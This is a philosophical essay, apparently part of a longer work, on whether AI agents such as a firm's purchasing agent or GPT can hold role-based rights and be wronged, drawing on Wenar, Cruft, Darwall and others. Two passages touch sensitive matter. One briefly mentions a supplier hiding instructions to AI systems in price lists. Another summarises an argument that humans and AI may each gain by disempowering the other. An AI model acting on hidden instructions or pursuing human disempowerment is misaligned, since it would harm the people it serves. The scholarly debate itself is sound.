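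None of this gives GPT a right to stay switched on. Under the new Spec's section on human oversight, GPT should remain correctable and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown (Cornelißen, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Microsoft's draft code for its in-house models also bars them from resisting shutdown (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). Neither role gives its holder an obvious reason to want protection from shutdown, so even if someone had a duty not to shut the model down, Wenar's second condition would probably not be met.

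Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, whereas the Spec consists of principles and rules of action. Rules fit Wenar's theory more easily, because they specify what the holder of a role must do and so what it needs. A description of good character describes the occupant more than the role. If Claude is curious by temperament, that doesn't give it a right to answers, just as a bartender's curiosity doesn't give him a right to hear his customers' secrets. Even if Claude has reason to want something, it has a claim-right to it only if somebody has a duty towards Claude. Anthropic lets Claude end abusive conversations, but this permission doesn't create a claim-right, since it puts no duty on users.

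### Employees

Employment law gives employers many duties towards employees, so an AI system that counted as an employee would have many rights. But according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, AI systems are legal objects, without rights or duties, everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. An employee is a party to a contract of employment, and an object can't be a party to any contract. The duties to pay wages and allow holidays are therefore duties towards a kind that doesn't include AI systems. AI systems don't meet Wenar's first condition, so we don't need to ask what they want.

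A legislature could give AI systems the kind of legal personhood that companies have. Legal persons of this kind can make contracts, as Alexander and Simon (2026) note in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, but that wouldn't be enough to make them employees. If an office hires a cleaning company, it has to pay the company's invoices, but it doesn't owe the company paid leave. Employment law protects the human beings who do the cleaning. An AI system that became a legal person might well be in the same position as the cleaning company, with the rights of a contractor but not those of an employee.

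Under employment law, a firm can't make an AI system an employee just by calling it one, giving it a staff number and putting it on the organization chart. When a court decides whether a courier is an employee, it looks at how she works as well as what the firm calls her. Otherwise, firms could avoid paying for holidays by calling everyone a contractor.

The title could matter within the firm's staff handbook, which is a separate system of norms. Suppose the handbook requires managers to pay every employee a £200 bonus at Christmas. A billionaire who works in a museum for pleasure has no use for her £200 bonus, but she has a right to it because employees, as employees, want to be paid. So if the AI system belongs to the handbook's kind "employee", it has a right to £200 even if it has no use for money.

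An AI system listed as an employee on a firm's chart should not count as one under the bonus rule, because the rule was written for people who work for pay and the firm used the word in another sense when it added the system to the chart. But if the handbook said that managers must tell all employees, human or AI, when priorities change, the system would have a right to be told, since it couldn't do its work properly otherwise. The firm could have given it the same right under any title.

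### Agents

Software developers use the word "agent" more loosely than lawyers, for whom an agent must have agreed to act for a principal.

Besides indemnifying an agent, a principal must pay her any fee they have agreed. He must also deal with her fairly, which includes warning her about dangers he knows of and she doesn't. Suppose an antiques dealer sends an agent to inspect some chairs in a barn, and he knows the floor is rotten but she doesn't. The dealer has a duty to warn her, agents as such want to be warned, and a court may properly award her damages if she falls through. So she has a claim-right to the warning.

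A computer program doesn't seem to qualify as an agent under agency law because, as *AI Agents and the Law* points out, software doesn't agree to anything. If so, the purchasing agent is an agent only in the sense developers use, and the firm owes it none of the duties a principal owes an agent.

Two legal theorists, Samir Chopra and Laurence White, want the law to treat programs as agents. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personhood for AI, traces their argument to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person playing chess against a computer does best by treating the program as if it wanted to win, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Chopra and White argue that if this stance is the best way to interpret and predict a program's behaviour, we should consider the program an intentional agent, and that the law can regard it as having duties to the person it acts for.

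Those are the program's duties to its principal. If judges accepted the proposal and left the rest of agency law unchanged, principals would also have duties to programs, but most of these would require nothing in practice. A principal would owe no payment to a program that had agreed no fee and spent no money of its own. The duty to warn is a more promising source of rights. Suppose the firm knows that a supplier hides instructions to AI systems in its price lists, and sends its purchasing agent to read one without a warning. An agent, as an agent, has a reason to want to know about tricks that would turn it against its principal. If judges extended the duty to such dangers, the system would have a right to the warning, even if being tricked did it no harm.

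*Tool or Colleague?* quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley against this kind of mixture: "It is not possible to treat something as both a tool and a colleague." This seems too strong. Police forces own dogs and issue them to officers much as they issue radios, but many officers treat their dogs as partners. Perhaps they can do so only because a dog, unlike a radio, has a life of its own.

### What people owe the purchasing agent

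On the kind-desire theory, the supplier owes the 200 brackets to the firm. The relevant system of norms is contract law. Sellers have a duty to deliver goods to buyers, buyers, as buyers, want the goods delivered, and a court may enforce the duty. The firm is legally the buyer because it is the party to the contract.

The purchasing agent has a reason, as purchasing agent, to want the brackets too. But the duty to deliver them doesn't refer to the agent, just as the prisoners' duty to stay in prison doesn't refer to the warden, who wants them to stay. The same would be true of a human buyer. If the order happened to say "deliver to the purchasing agent", a literal reading of Wenar's first condition might give the agent a claim, which is one more reason to doubt that the wording of a duty should matter so much.

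On the kind-desire theory, the agent has a stronger case for rights inside the firm. Suppose company policy requires warehouse staff to send the purchasing agent accurate stock figures every morning. The staff have a duty to whoever holds the purchasing job, the job gives its holder a reason to want the figures, and a manager may make the staff send them. The agent therefore has a claim-right to the figures within the firm's policy. On the several-functions theory, the agent's need for the figures didn't ground a right of provision because the need was really the firm's, but on the kind-desire theory it doesn't matter whose need it is.

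This is a modest right, and the firm can abolish it by changing the policy. It also depends on the agent having a reason to want the stock figures. A duty to keep the factory supplied would give it one. But if Sampaio is right that only something capable of intentional action can have duties, an agent without that capacity has no such duty, and we have to treat "purchasing agent" like "promisee", as a role whose norms ascribe a want directly. Anyone who understands what a purchasing agent does knows that it wants stock figures, but a lawnmower wants petrol in the same sense.

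### Who writes the wants?

OpenAI decides what duties GPT has, so it has a lot of influence over what GPT wants. Mowshowitz points out that "love humanity" and "be curious" used to be whole sections of the Spec, and that OpenAI has cut them back as part of retiring its style guidance. While "be curious" was a section, one could have argued that the assistant, as such, had a reason to want people to answer its questions. That argument is weaker now, though only a document has changed. Both sections were also at the user level, meaning users could explicitly override them, so on this argument a user could have removed the want, at least for one conversation, by telling the model to stop being curious.

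The company has also decided against giving its models a broad desire to benefit humanity. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that this is its own goal and not one that it wants models to pursue autonomously. It reasonably worries that training them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would require it to decide a very broad range of moral questions. So GPT can't base a right on needing something to benefit humanity, as a doctor might base one on needing something to treat the sick.

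A developer could also write a role whose holder wants only to serve. The holder could then have a right to better instructions but not to be left alone. The developer might even give it a right to something we normally regard as a harm. Wenar denies that condemned prisoners have a right to be shot, because prisoners as such have no reason to want it. Suppose, however, that a developer's staff have a duty to delete any model that misbehaves, and that the developer writes in the role document that models want to be deleted if they misbehave. All three conditions now seem to hold, so a misbehaving model has a claim-right that the staff delete it. By the same reasoning, a dictator could apparently give condemned prisoners a right to be shot by writing a code on which they, as loyal citizens, want this.

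Wenar can reply that writing down a want isn't enough. A kind-based desire is a reason to want something, and the dictator doesn't give prisoners a reason to want to be shot by announcing that they have one. Promisees have a reason to want people to keep promises because of what promising does in people's lives, and no single author decided that. On this view, a developer's document is only one piece of evidence about what assistants want. How users and other developers understand the role also counts, and they may well disagree with the document. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new Spec and admits that its models don't yet fully reflect it.

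The developer's power is also limited in that a company's document can't settle what AI systems want for the purposes of the law, since one system of norms has to support all three conditions. Suppose a statute required developers to let an independent reviewer question a model before they delete it. A developer couldn't defeat the model's claim to that review by writing in its manual that models prefer to skip it. The claim would depend on what the statute and the wider law implied that models have reason to want.

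Masters used to define what a good servant wants, usually in ways that suited the masters. The kind-desire theory can still protect the servant, because she is also a human being, and no employer can change what human beings have reason to want. An AI system without welfare may belong to no kind that protects it in this way. Nobody can say with confidence which systems lack welfare, so we cannot dismiss this lack of protection by assuming that such a system has nothing to lose.

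### Model, copy or character?

Suppose the firm replaces the AI model behind its purchasing agent overnight, and the warehouse sends the stock figures as usual the next morning. It's unclear whether the right to those figures still belongs to the same thing.

Many role-based rights pass to whoever next holds the role. When a judge retires, court officers start obeying her successor. But some claims stay with the person who held it. If a firm's human buyer resigns, the firm still owes last month's wages to her, not to her replacement. To apply this distinction to an AI system, we need to know what occupied the role.

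OpenAI's change of name from "the assistant" to "GPT" doesn't help much, because "GPT" seems to name a kind with several members. As Cornelißen explains, the Spec applies to OpenAI's GPT models in general, both in ChatGPT and in the interface developers use to build their own products. "GPT" does sound like the name of a particular thing, whereas "the assistant" sounds like a role that various things might fill.

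Perhaps the occupant of the role is the model itself, the set of trained numbers that all its users share. The same model might also work as purchasing agent for the firm's main competitor and as sales agent for the bracket supplier. The theory allows for the conflicting wants, since a person can also want one thing as a mother and another as a judge. But the warehouse would then owe its confidential stock figures to something that also works for the competitor, and no firm would agree to that.

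A single running copy is too small a unit to hold a right to the warehouse's figures. On a busy morning, the firm might run forty copies at once, each negotiating with one supplier for ten minutes, and the warehouse doesn't owe each copy a separate set of figures.

A third candidate is the character, such as a cheerful "Rosie" that the firm has its system play. When an actor plays Hamlet, the stagehands owe working lights to the actor, who wants them, and owe nothing to Hamlet, who wants revenge. This suggests looking for a right-holder in whatever plays the character. But an actor has wants of his own outside the role, and it isn't clear that anything playing Rosie does.

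Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest a better answer in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They focus on long-running agents that keep a record of their state, remember past dealings and adapt over time, rather than on the models that power them. They also argue that anything with rights or responsibilities must be addressable, meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it face the consequences of what it does. Humans are addressable through their bodies and names, and companies through their registrations and headquarters. An AI agent could be listed in a register or have a cryptographic identity.

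By this standard, the occupant of the purchasing job is the whole arrangement that has the firm's records, permissions and email account. It can survive a change of model, much as a company survives a change of directors. The stock figures still go to the same place after the change, so the right is unaffected.

Alexander and Simon discuss a different question, what it would take for a future AI person to go on existing. They say that on many leading theories, such a system would survive suspension if someone saved both its weights (the trained numbers) and its current state. They leave open whether it would survive being restarted on a different server. On a view that ties the system's existence to its weights, replacing the model on Wednesday would have ended one system and begun another.

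The two answers are compatible because they suit different rights. We can respect a right to stock figures if we know where to send them. But to respect a right against suffering, we would have to know what suffers, which we couldn't learn from an email account.

### Does an ambulance have a right of way?

The problem with the lawnmower is easier to see with ambulances. In many countries, drivers have a legal duty to give way to an ambulance with its siren on. Ambulances, as ambulances, need a clear road, and the police may fine drivers who block one. If an artefact wants whatever it needs to fulfil its function, all three conditions hold, and the ambulance has a claim-right that drivers give way. People do say that ambulances have a right of way, but a driver who blocks one wrongs the patient or the crew, if anyone, and not the vehicle.

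Ordinary cars would have rights too. If the law requires owners to keep their cars' brakes working, and cars as such want working brakes, then every car has a right to working brakes. Any theory that implies this needs a restriction.

Wenar already has part of an answer, because his class of natural kinds excludes cars, which have no interests. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby explains why cars can seem to have them. *Tool or Colleague?* reports her objection to Dennett that it makes sense to treat computers as having purposes only because people made them and intended to use them. A thermostat's aim of keeping the room warm comes from whoever wants a warm room. On her view, an ambulance's need for a clear road is the need of the people who use it.

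Something artificial could have wants of its own. Farmers have bred some chickens to grow so fast that their legs can barely support them. Fast growth is the purpose humans gave the breed, but a chicken of this breed has no reason to want it and has a strong reason to want to walk without pain. Similarly, if an AI system had welfare, its makers' purposes would explain why it exists, but its own interests would determine what it wanted. Wenar's definition of a kind is broad enough to include such systems without our having to call them natural. But an AI system without welfare would get nothing from this class.

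Social roles still remain, and "ambulance" looks rather like one, since any van with the right equipment could do the job and the job comes with rules. To exclude the ambulance while admitting the purchasing agent, we have to look again at what it is to have a reason to want something. It is hard to see how anything could be a reason for a van, which has no welfare and doesn't respond to considerations. A comatose patient can't respond to reasons, but things can go well or badly for him, so there are reasons for people to treat him one way and for him to want that treatment. A purchasing agent that compares a supplier's record with the production schedule may not have welfare, but it does seem to respond to considerations for and against extending a deadline.

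This restriction is plausible, but it weakens an apparent advantage of the kind-desire theory, which seemed able to give an AI system rights without our knowing whether it has welfare or makes choices. If only things with welfare or some ability to respond to reasons can have kind-based wants, we need to know whether the system has either. Still, the ability to respond to reasons that this requires may fall well short of what a will theorist requires.

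Fasel (2025), in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, also proposes to base entitlements on group membership, but for a different reason. Some people fear that rights for intelligent robots would blur the line between robots and humans and so weaken human rights. Fasel thinks this fear is justified when scholars base a robot's entitlements on its individual characteristics. If a robot has rights because it is sentient, someone might ask whether a human who isn't sentient should keep hers. Fasel would therefore base any legal rights or personhood for robots on their "quasi species", and has made a similar proposal about animals.

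Like Wenar's natural kinds, Fasel's quasi species would protect individuals who lack what is typical of their group. A damaged robot could keep the rights of its quasi species, as the comatose patient keeps his. But while the patient is clearly human, it is harder to decide which group an artificial system belongs to. The purchasing agent could count as a language model, as a member of one company's range of models or as a piece of office software, and each grouping might suggest different wants. If lawmakers choose a grouping because it gives the result they prefer, it provides no independent reason for that result. Fasel's proposal concerns robots with bodies, which may be somewhat easier to group.

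### Robots that can say no

In *Robot rights in joint action*, Löhr (2022) argues that even robots without sentience could have rights against the people they work with. These rights are much more modest than a right to vote or marry. If Arnold and Anita are walking together and he goes too fast for her, she is entitled to ask him to slow down. If they are hiking and he wanders off without a word, she is entitled to an explanation. Building a house or cooking soup together creates similar entitlements, and no outside authority has to enforce them.

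Löhr then imagines that Anita has no conscious experience but behaves exactly as before, and that Arnold cheats at chess. It still seems right for Anita to object, and by objecting she still tells Arnold what he must do if he wants to keep playing, which is what objections usually do. Löhr next supposes that Anita is a robot that behaves in the same way, and sees no reason why she couldn't object as a robot if she could as a human without experience. Criticism presupposes that the other party wasn't entitled to act as he did. So if the robot's criticism is appropriate, the robot had an entitlement.

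The argument depends on the assumption that the function of words like "entitled" mainly determines their correct use, and that a primary function of such words is to help people cooperate. Löhr claims only that this isn't implausible. A critic could accept that such talk is useful without accepting that it is true. For example, parents sometimes tell a toddler to say sorry to a table he has kicked. This may help teach him manners, but nobody concludes that the table was owed an apology.

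Löhr has an answer to the objection about the table. The robot must be able to assess whether a criticism is justified and adjust what it does. Above all, it must be able to state its conditions for cooperating and refuse to continue if others don't meet them, which neither a table nor an ambulance can do. In Löhr's example, a robot builder tells its partner that it will abandon the house if he keeps buying the wrong wood.

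Wenar's theory could reach many of the same verdicts. "Partner in a joint project" is a role, and partners as such want each other to turn up on time and buy the right wood. But Wenar doesn't require a partner to be able to walk out. Löhr does, which gives him a clear way to exclude artefacts and leads to different results for different AI systems. The purchasing agent may stop dealing with an abusive supplier, so it can warn a salesman that it will place no more orders unless he calms down. It comes close to Löhr's robot, and by his argument the salesman may owe it an apology. GPT has less room to set conditions of its own. It can warn a user that his plan is foolish, and OpenAI's safety boundaries limit what it will help with, but it should otherwise let him go ahead.

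However, the refusal test has the strange consequence that a firm could remove its agent's entitlements by removing its permission to walk away. A human buyer would still be entitled to civility from suppliers even if her manager told her to put up with anything from them. Löhr could say that she could still refuse and would only get in trouble for it. But an AI system trained never to refuse might really have lost that ability. So a developer can keep an AI system from having entitlements on Löhr's account, as well as on Wenar's, by giving it a role in which it only serves others.

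### Personhood as a decision

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a status that communities confer, consisting of a bundle of rights and responsibilities, so they would not look for the missing fact about wants or abilities. A community can give an AI system only the parts of this bundle that solve some problem. For instance, it could let a system make contracts and face sanctions without giving it a vote or settling whether it is conscious.

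Their main example is an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later, it harms someone, and there is nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the ship causes damage, a court can arrest it and, if nobody defends it, sell it to pay the victim. A court could similarly seize the AI system's money or stop its software from running. Their example for rights is the Whanganui River, whose legal personhood they describe as a way of bringing together two legal traditions. They wonder whether a community might one day feel similar obligations to an AI system that had taught its children and preserved its language for generations.

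*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* interprets both examples differently. Lawsuits against things, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), let a court decide who gets property when its owner is absent or unknown. Nobody thought the casks were responsible for anything. In the river cases, the legal person is strictly an organization of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself. The paper seems right about the casks. A court that sells a ship to pay a victim owes the ship nothing, so the comparison supports giving AI systems something like liabilities, but not claim-rights. Leibo and colleagues can accept this, since they think responsibilities and rights don't have to go together.

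Conferral solves some of Wenar's problems. The town council can give everyone born on a Tuesday a right to a tulip without finding any prior reason to want tulips, and a legislature could likewise give AI agents a right to an independent review before deletion. Registration would settle which thing has the right. But we can use conferral to identify whom a duty is owed to only if the community has decided. When the supplier promised 200 brackets, nobody had conferred anything on the purchasing agent, and we still needed a reason to say that the supplier owed the brackets to the firm.

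A deeper disagreement is whether a community can be wrong about who is a person. Leibo and colleagues hold that anyone who argues that an AI system is a person is making a political claim that certain obligations should take priority, and that there is no further fact for the community to discover. Alexander and Simon distinguish corporate persons, which the state creates, from natural persons, whom it merely recognizes. On this distinction, a state that refuses to recognize a natural person is mistaken, and she is still a person.

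They think that sentience and the capacity for self-governance are the usual criteria for natural personhood, and that current language models don't meet the leading criteria. If they are right, a legislature that made today's AI purchasing agents legal persons would be creating corporate persons, which it could dissolve at its discretion.

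## If a right attached to a role is violated, is the AI system itself wronged?

Suppose company policy requires Dan, a warehouse worker, to send the AI purchasing agent accurate stock figures every morning. On Tuesday he makes the figures up because he can't be bothered to count. On the kind-desire theory, Dan has violated the agent's claim-right. People usually think that anyone who violates a right wrongs its holder, which suggests that Dan has wronged a piece of software. Many people who accept that the policy gives the software a claim will find it much harder to believe that Dan has wronged it.

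Wenar can avoid the conclusion because he separates ascribing a right from justifying it. A gang's collector can have a right to a shopkeeper's money within the gang's code, though the shopkeeper does not morally wrong him by refusing to pay. Similarly, the purchasing agent can have a right to the stock figures even if Dan has done nothing to the agent that matters morally. But this separation also makes it harder to explain why violating a human's role-based rights wrongs her.

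### Cruft's puzzle

In *Why is it disrespectful to violate rights?*, Cruft (2013) holds that violating a duty you owe to someone disrespects that person. A violation here means a breach without justification or excuse, so a paramedic who runs across your lawn to reach a dying man doesn't disrespect you. The claim also covers duties that people have invented, provided those duties are morally justified. For example, a footballer who deliberately trips an opponent disrespects the opponent as well as the rules of football.

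Cruft thinks it makes sense to say that violating a right wrongs its holder only if the right rests on something important about the holder. In *Human rights as rights*, Cruft calls a right "individualistically justified" if some feature of the holder matters enough, for its own sake, to be a powerful and undefeated ground for a right that protects or respects that feature. Your right not to be dismembered easily meets this condition, because your body matters enough whether or not anyone else benefits from keeping it whole. Your right to your pen does not meet it, because losing the pen would hardly affect you, and you have the right because a system of property serves the common good. Cruft says the same of the rights that traffic regulations create, and of a scientist's right to pursue research that might undermine cherished religious beliefs, which rests on the value of knowledge.

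Stealing your pen seems to disrespect you. But if your right to the pen rests on the interests of society, it is unclear why the thief has disrespected you and not society.

Cruft grants that two of Wenar's three classes of rights avoid the problem. The rights of natural kinds rest on their holders' interests, and rights that enable people to perform their duties also do something for those people. The problem remains for the rights of owners, promisees and others whose roles come with wants but no relevant duties.

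The stock figures enable the purchasing agent to do its job, but if the AI system has no welfare, its doing the job well seems to matter only because the factory needs parts. Helping a human buyer to do her job is partly for her sake, particularly if Mullins is right that performing a worthwhile role is good for the person who performs it. Cruft doesn't require welfare, since a holder's autonomy or status could also justify a right individualistically. An AI system would pass the test if its ability to govern itself mattered for its own sake, and not just because it was useful to the firm.

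### Respect without concern for welfare

Schaab accepts that property rights may rest on the interests of society, and that stealing the pen disrespects its owner. Schaab reconciles these claims by denying that respect must be a response to something valuable about the person, such as her well-being. This reply relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between respecting a person and caring about her.

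In Darwall's example, you are standing on somebody's foot. You might move because she is in pain and pain is bad. That gives everyone a reason to reduce the pain, and it could even favor staying where you are, for instance if moving would cause worse pain elsewhere. Or you might move because she has the authority to tell you to get off her foot. This reason applies specifically to you and doesn't depend on which outcome is best overall. Moving for this reason is a way of respecting her, while moving only because of the pain is caring about her without yet respecting her.

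Schaab combines this with contractualism, the view that we owe it to each other to follow principles that nobody can reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon, a leading contractualist, holds that people may reject a principle only for generic reasons, which anyone in a certain kind of situation would have, whatever her own psychology. Schaab proposes to include kind-based desires among these reasons. Society may have accepted "it's mine" as a ground for complaint because property benefits everyone, but a woman whose umbrella you take can just say that it's hers, without mentioning those benefits. If you accept this complaint from other owners but ignore it from her, you treat her as having less authority than they have, even if she never liked the umbrella.

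This seems right about the umbrella, and it explains how a convention can create new ways to insult people. For example, walking to the front becomes an insult once people start queuing.

Schaab draws on Wenar's theory of rights, although Wenar has criticized contractualism. Wenar objected that contractualism seems to give each right to whoever has the strongest complaint, but a promisee may lose almost nothing when somebody breaks a pointless promise. Schaab answers that promisees have a complaint because of their role, which gives them a reason to want promises kept whatever they personally stand to lose. Contractualists can therefore use Wenar's own theory to meet his objection.

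Another objection is that Schaab has shown only that the thief disrespects the owner as an owner. Perhaps the owner can shrug this off, as a referee might tell herself that the crowd is booing her role and not her. Schaab replies that a person's dignity depends partly on the roles her community recognizes, so she can't completely separate disrespect for the role from disrespect for herself. Schaab also suggests treating "person" as a further kind, whose members want others to respect the wants that come with their more specific roles.

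That answer helps the owner and the human buyer but makes the AI system's position worse. It assumes that the occupant of a role is a person with equal standing, and explains how ignoring a role-based want can disrespect the occupant by denying that standing. If the purchasing agent has no such standing, Dan has ignored what purchasing agents want without treating anyone as an inferior.

*Rights, Wronging, and Equality of Status* suggests that even among people the connection between rights and wrongs is weaker than Cruft and Schaab think. It uses "wronging" only for treatment that makes the victim's resentment fitting and puts the wrongdoer in her moral debt. Someone who prevents a slaveholder from exercising his legal rights over other people owes him nothing, so making an interest a legal right doesn't by itself make it a moral claim.

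On this view, violating a conventional right reliably wrongs its holder only in a "society of equals", where the distribution of rights is fair to everyone's interests and any inequality in it is compatible with treating citizens as equals. Ignoring even a trivial right there amounts to thinking that your own trivial interests matter more than the holder's. The argument again requires the holder to be the violator's equal. A firm could write fair rules about its AI system, but that wouldn't make the system Dan's moral equal.

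### Can the purchasing agent demand anything?

Darwall also thinks respect is always reciprocal, so anyone with the authority to hold others accountable must be someone others can hold accountable. This requires the ability to recognize that a demand is justified and to act on it for that reason, which Darwall calls "second-personal competence". So if Schaab's reply explains the wrong in violating role-based rights, we have to check whether the holder has this ability.

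Schaab's requirement is close to the will theory's but easier to meet. The will theory requires a right-holder to control the duty, whereas Schaab requires only the authority to demand that others perform it. A worker who can't waive her right to safe conditions can still demand them. She doesn't need to voice the demand, because Schaab holds that some demands are in force whether or not anyone makes them. Schaab adds that children and comatose people have the capacity to make demands, though they can't exercise control over duties, a claim that is easier to accept about a ten-year-old than about a comatose patient.

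Some philosophers use demands to explain what rights are, as well as why violating them is disrespectful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups several of their views as demand theories. Darwall holds that having a claim-right includes the authority to resist, complain and perhaps obtain compensation. For John Skorupski, rights specify what their holders may demand, and demanding something implies that it is permissible to compel the other party to do it, or to exact compensation if he doesn't. Margaret Gilbert's theory covers only what she calls "demand-rights". A promisee has one because she has the standing to demand that the promisor keep his word, and Gilbert explains this standing by a joint commitment between them. Demand theories have no special difficulty with unwaivable rights, but they share the will theory's difficulty in explaining how beings that can't demand anything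 could have rights.

Suppose that on Wednesday the purchasing agent notices that the figures look wrong and sends Dan a message insisting on a recount. A library's computer sends out overdue notices, but the library demands the books back. Unlike that computer, the purchasing agent can accept an excuse and withdraw the complaint if Dan answers that a flood has closed the warehouse. This looks something like second-personal competence, but Darwall also requires that the party freely endorse the demand. It is hard to say whether the system does that or only produces the reply that a person who freely endorsed the demand would give.

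Even if the system does make a demand, it may be doing so on the firm's behalf. On Skorupski's theory, the question is who may compel Dan to recount, and that is presumably his manager, acting for the firm. On Gilbert's, it is whether Dan and the system have made a joint commitment, and Dan may say that he made a commitment only to his employer. So on the demand theories, the firm has a better case than its purchasing agent for being the party Dan has wronged. The same reasoning would apply to a human buyer's demand for the figures, but she would also have demands of her own, such as that Dan not make a fool of her.

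Löhr argues that a robot's entitlements in joint action don't reduce to those of the company that owns it. If a robot cook puts too much salt in the soup, its human partner wants the robot to explain itself. It might reply that it is going to add water, while the company could only describe the algorithm. This is a good reason to talk to the robot, but it doesn't settle who owes what to whom. Passengers ask the guard why their train is late because she is likely to know, even though she doesn't owe them a punctual train. Löhr also says that none of this gives a robot a right not to be harmed.

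Schaab considers two responses for beings that can't make demands. The first is to accept that we don't disrespect them by violating their rights. The second is that a community might attribute demands to them, which people would then have to take into account as if the beings had made them. Schaab thinks the second deserves more work, but admits that it may show only that we fall short of our own standards when we mistreat such beings, not that we disrespect them.

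This difficulty is worse for an AI system without welfare. Many countries have rules about how to treat the national flag, and they could also appoint an official to make demands on its behalf. Someone who dragged the flag through the mud would still be insulting the country rather than the flag. A dog can't make demands either, but a person who kicks it does something bad to the dog, so we can say that he wrongs it, even if "disrespect" isn't quite the right word.

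Cruft also objects that anyone may demand that a thief return a stolen umbrella, so the standing to demand can't explain why the owner in particular is the victim. Schaab answers, following Darwall, that the owner has a special standing. Bystanders may blame the thief, but only the owner may resent him. Someone too saintly to resent anything could still have this standing, because it depends on whether resentment would be appropriate. But it is doubtful that resentment could be appropriate for something with no feelings, which brings Schaab's reply closer to the view that rights depend on feelings.

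### No moral rights without welfare or emotion

In *AI As a Moral Right-Holder*, Basl and Bowen (2020) apply the interest theory, on which an AI system has moral rights only if it has interests or well-being. They argue that the systems of the time had no well-being and so no moral rights. They add that it may be hard to tell whether future systems have well-being, which makes it ethically risky to develop certain kinds of AI.

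A defender of the purchasing agent might say that it has interests in a thin sense, because accurate stock figures help it pursue its goal. Basl (2014), in *Machines as moral patients we shouldn't care about (yet)*, called non-psychological interests "teleo interests" and argued that people needn't be concerned about them even if current machines have them. A kind-based want for stock figures looks very much like a teleo interest. If it is one, the agent can have the want, and even the right that depends on it, without this giving Dan any moral reason to count the stock.

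Sunstein (2026), in *Does AI Have Rights?*, argues that the capacity to experience emotions, such as sadness, joy and distress, is necessary and sufficient for having rights. In *Who Has Rights?*, he presents this as a friendly amendment to Bentham, who thought the important question about animals was whether they could suffer. On Sunstein's view, a being that could feel joy or boredom but never suffered would have rights too. He holds that an AI system that only mimics emotions has no rights, and that being able to protect itself doesn't give it any, since airplanes can do that too.

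Sunstein says that there is no fact of the matter here, and that he can only offer a picture he hopes readers will find congenial. Many will agree that a being with feelings is entitled to some protection, at least from cruelty. It is less obvious that a being without feelings can have no moral rights. Imagine a colleague who reasons well, keeps her promises and objects when other people break theirs, but who has never felt anything. According to Sunstein, we couldn't violate her moral rights by breaking a promise to her, because she has none. Someone who accepts Darwall's account of authority might well think that we wrong her, because she and we can hold each other accountable. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that debates about whether consciousness is necessary or sufficient for moral status or rights are far from settled.

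These sceptics can all accept that the purchasing agent has a right to the stock figures under the firm's policy. Basl and Bowen are concerned with moral rights, and a staff policy isn't a moral code. Sunstein says that AI without emotions isn't entitled to legal rights, but allows that people might grant it some for instrumental reasons. We can have rights that we weren't entitled to receive. For example, a film company isn't entitled to have parliament pass a tax break, but it has a right to the tax break once parliament passes it.

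Wenar's theory and Basl and Bowen's view do conflict over moral roles, however. Suppose you promise a chatbot that you will come back tomorrow to say how your job interview went, and then you forget. Morality requires us to keep promises to promisees, promisees as such want us to keep them, and it may be appropriate to hold us to them. If the chatbot counts as a promisee, Wenar's conditions seem to give it a moral claim-right, whether or not it has welfare. Basl and Bowen would have to deny this. Wenar could join them by saying that, morally, only someone who can be let down counts as a promisee. That is plausible, but it puts the requirement that seemed to be missing from the theory back into the moral norms.

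### Companies as right-holders

Companies already have rights that don't depend on their having feelings. If a café doesn't pay a bakery company's £3,000 invoice, it owes the money to the company, and a court will order it to pay. The law lets companies hold debts because this is useful to the people who own them, work for them and trade with them. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks neither instrumental reasons like these nor inherent ones, such as moral worth and autonomy, are yet enough to justify making AI systems legal persons.

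Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for AI rights as a means to human safety rather than as a kindness to AI. They argue that under today's law, humans and AI systems will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They think that giving AI systems some of the private-law rights that companies have, including the right to make contracts, would make such a conflict less likely.

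If AI systems had a legal right to fees as part of an arrangement that keeps people safe, cheating one out of a fee would violate its right and damage the arrangement. That could be a serious wrong, but it would be more like dodging a train fare than robbing a passenger. Dodging a fare is wrong because the railway depends on people paying, not because of anything done to the ticket machine.

The comparison with companies is less helpful when we ask who is wronged. We naturally say that the café wrongs the bakery, since the bakery is an organization of people who go without the money. Cruft also allows that some feature of a group might be important enough in itself to justify a group right. The purchasing agent isn't an organization of people. The firm's staff use it, and wronging them doesn't wrong the agent, just as damaging someone's car doesn't wrong the car. If an AI system had its own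 money and no owner, no person would go without the money when a fee went unpaid. The system's claim to the fee could be as good in law as the bakery's, but whoever refused to pay might wrong only the people who relied on others to respect such claims.

### What Dan owes, and to whom

If the purchasing agent has no welfare and no authority to make demands of its own, then Dan broke a duty he owed it under the policy but did not morally wrong it. He should still send it the correct figures, because the firm needs it to have them, and his manager may discipline him. He has wronged his employer, who pays him to count, and probably also the woman on the production line who had to stay late when the parts ran out, and he owes her an apology. Telling the agent that Tuesday's figures were false would let it correct its orders, but it has no resentment to appease and has suffered no loss that Dan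 must make up for.

*Rights, Wronging, and Equality of Status* allows that a spiteful violation can wrong someone even when the right itself deserves no respect, as when an Apartheid government takes away a white man's vote to punish him for protesting. Dan may also have acted out of spite, inventing the figures because he hates the software that replaced his friend. But his spite can wrong the software only if the software can be wronged, and Dan more likely insulted the firm that bought it.

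The difference between the AI system and a human buyer becomes clearer if the manager joins in. Suppose he wants to blame the buyer for the shortages, so he tells Dan to send her false figures. Dan has the firm's permission, or at least his manager's, but he still wrongs her. If the two of them do the same to an AI system without welfare or authority of its own, they may wrong the firm's owners, but they don't wrong the system. If the owners agreed to it, perhaps to test how the system handles bad data, nobody would have grounds for complaint.

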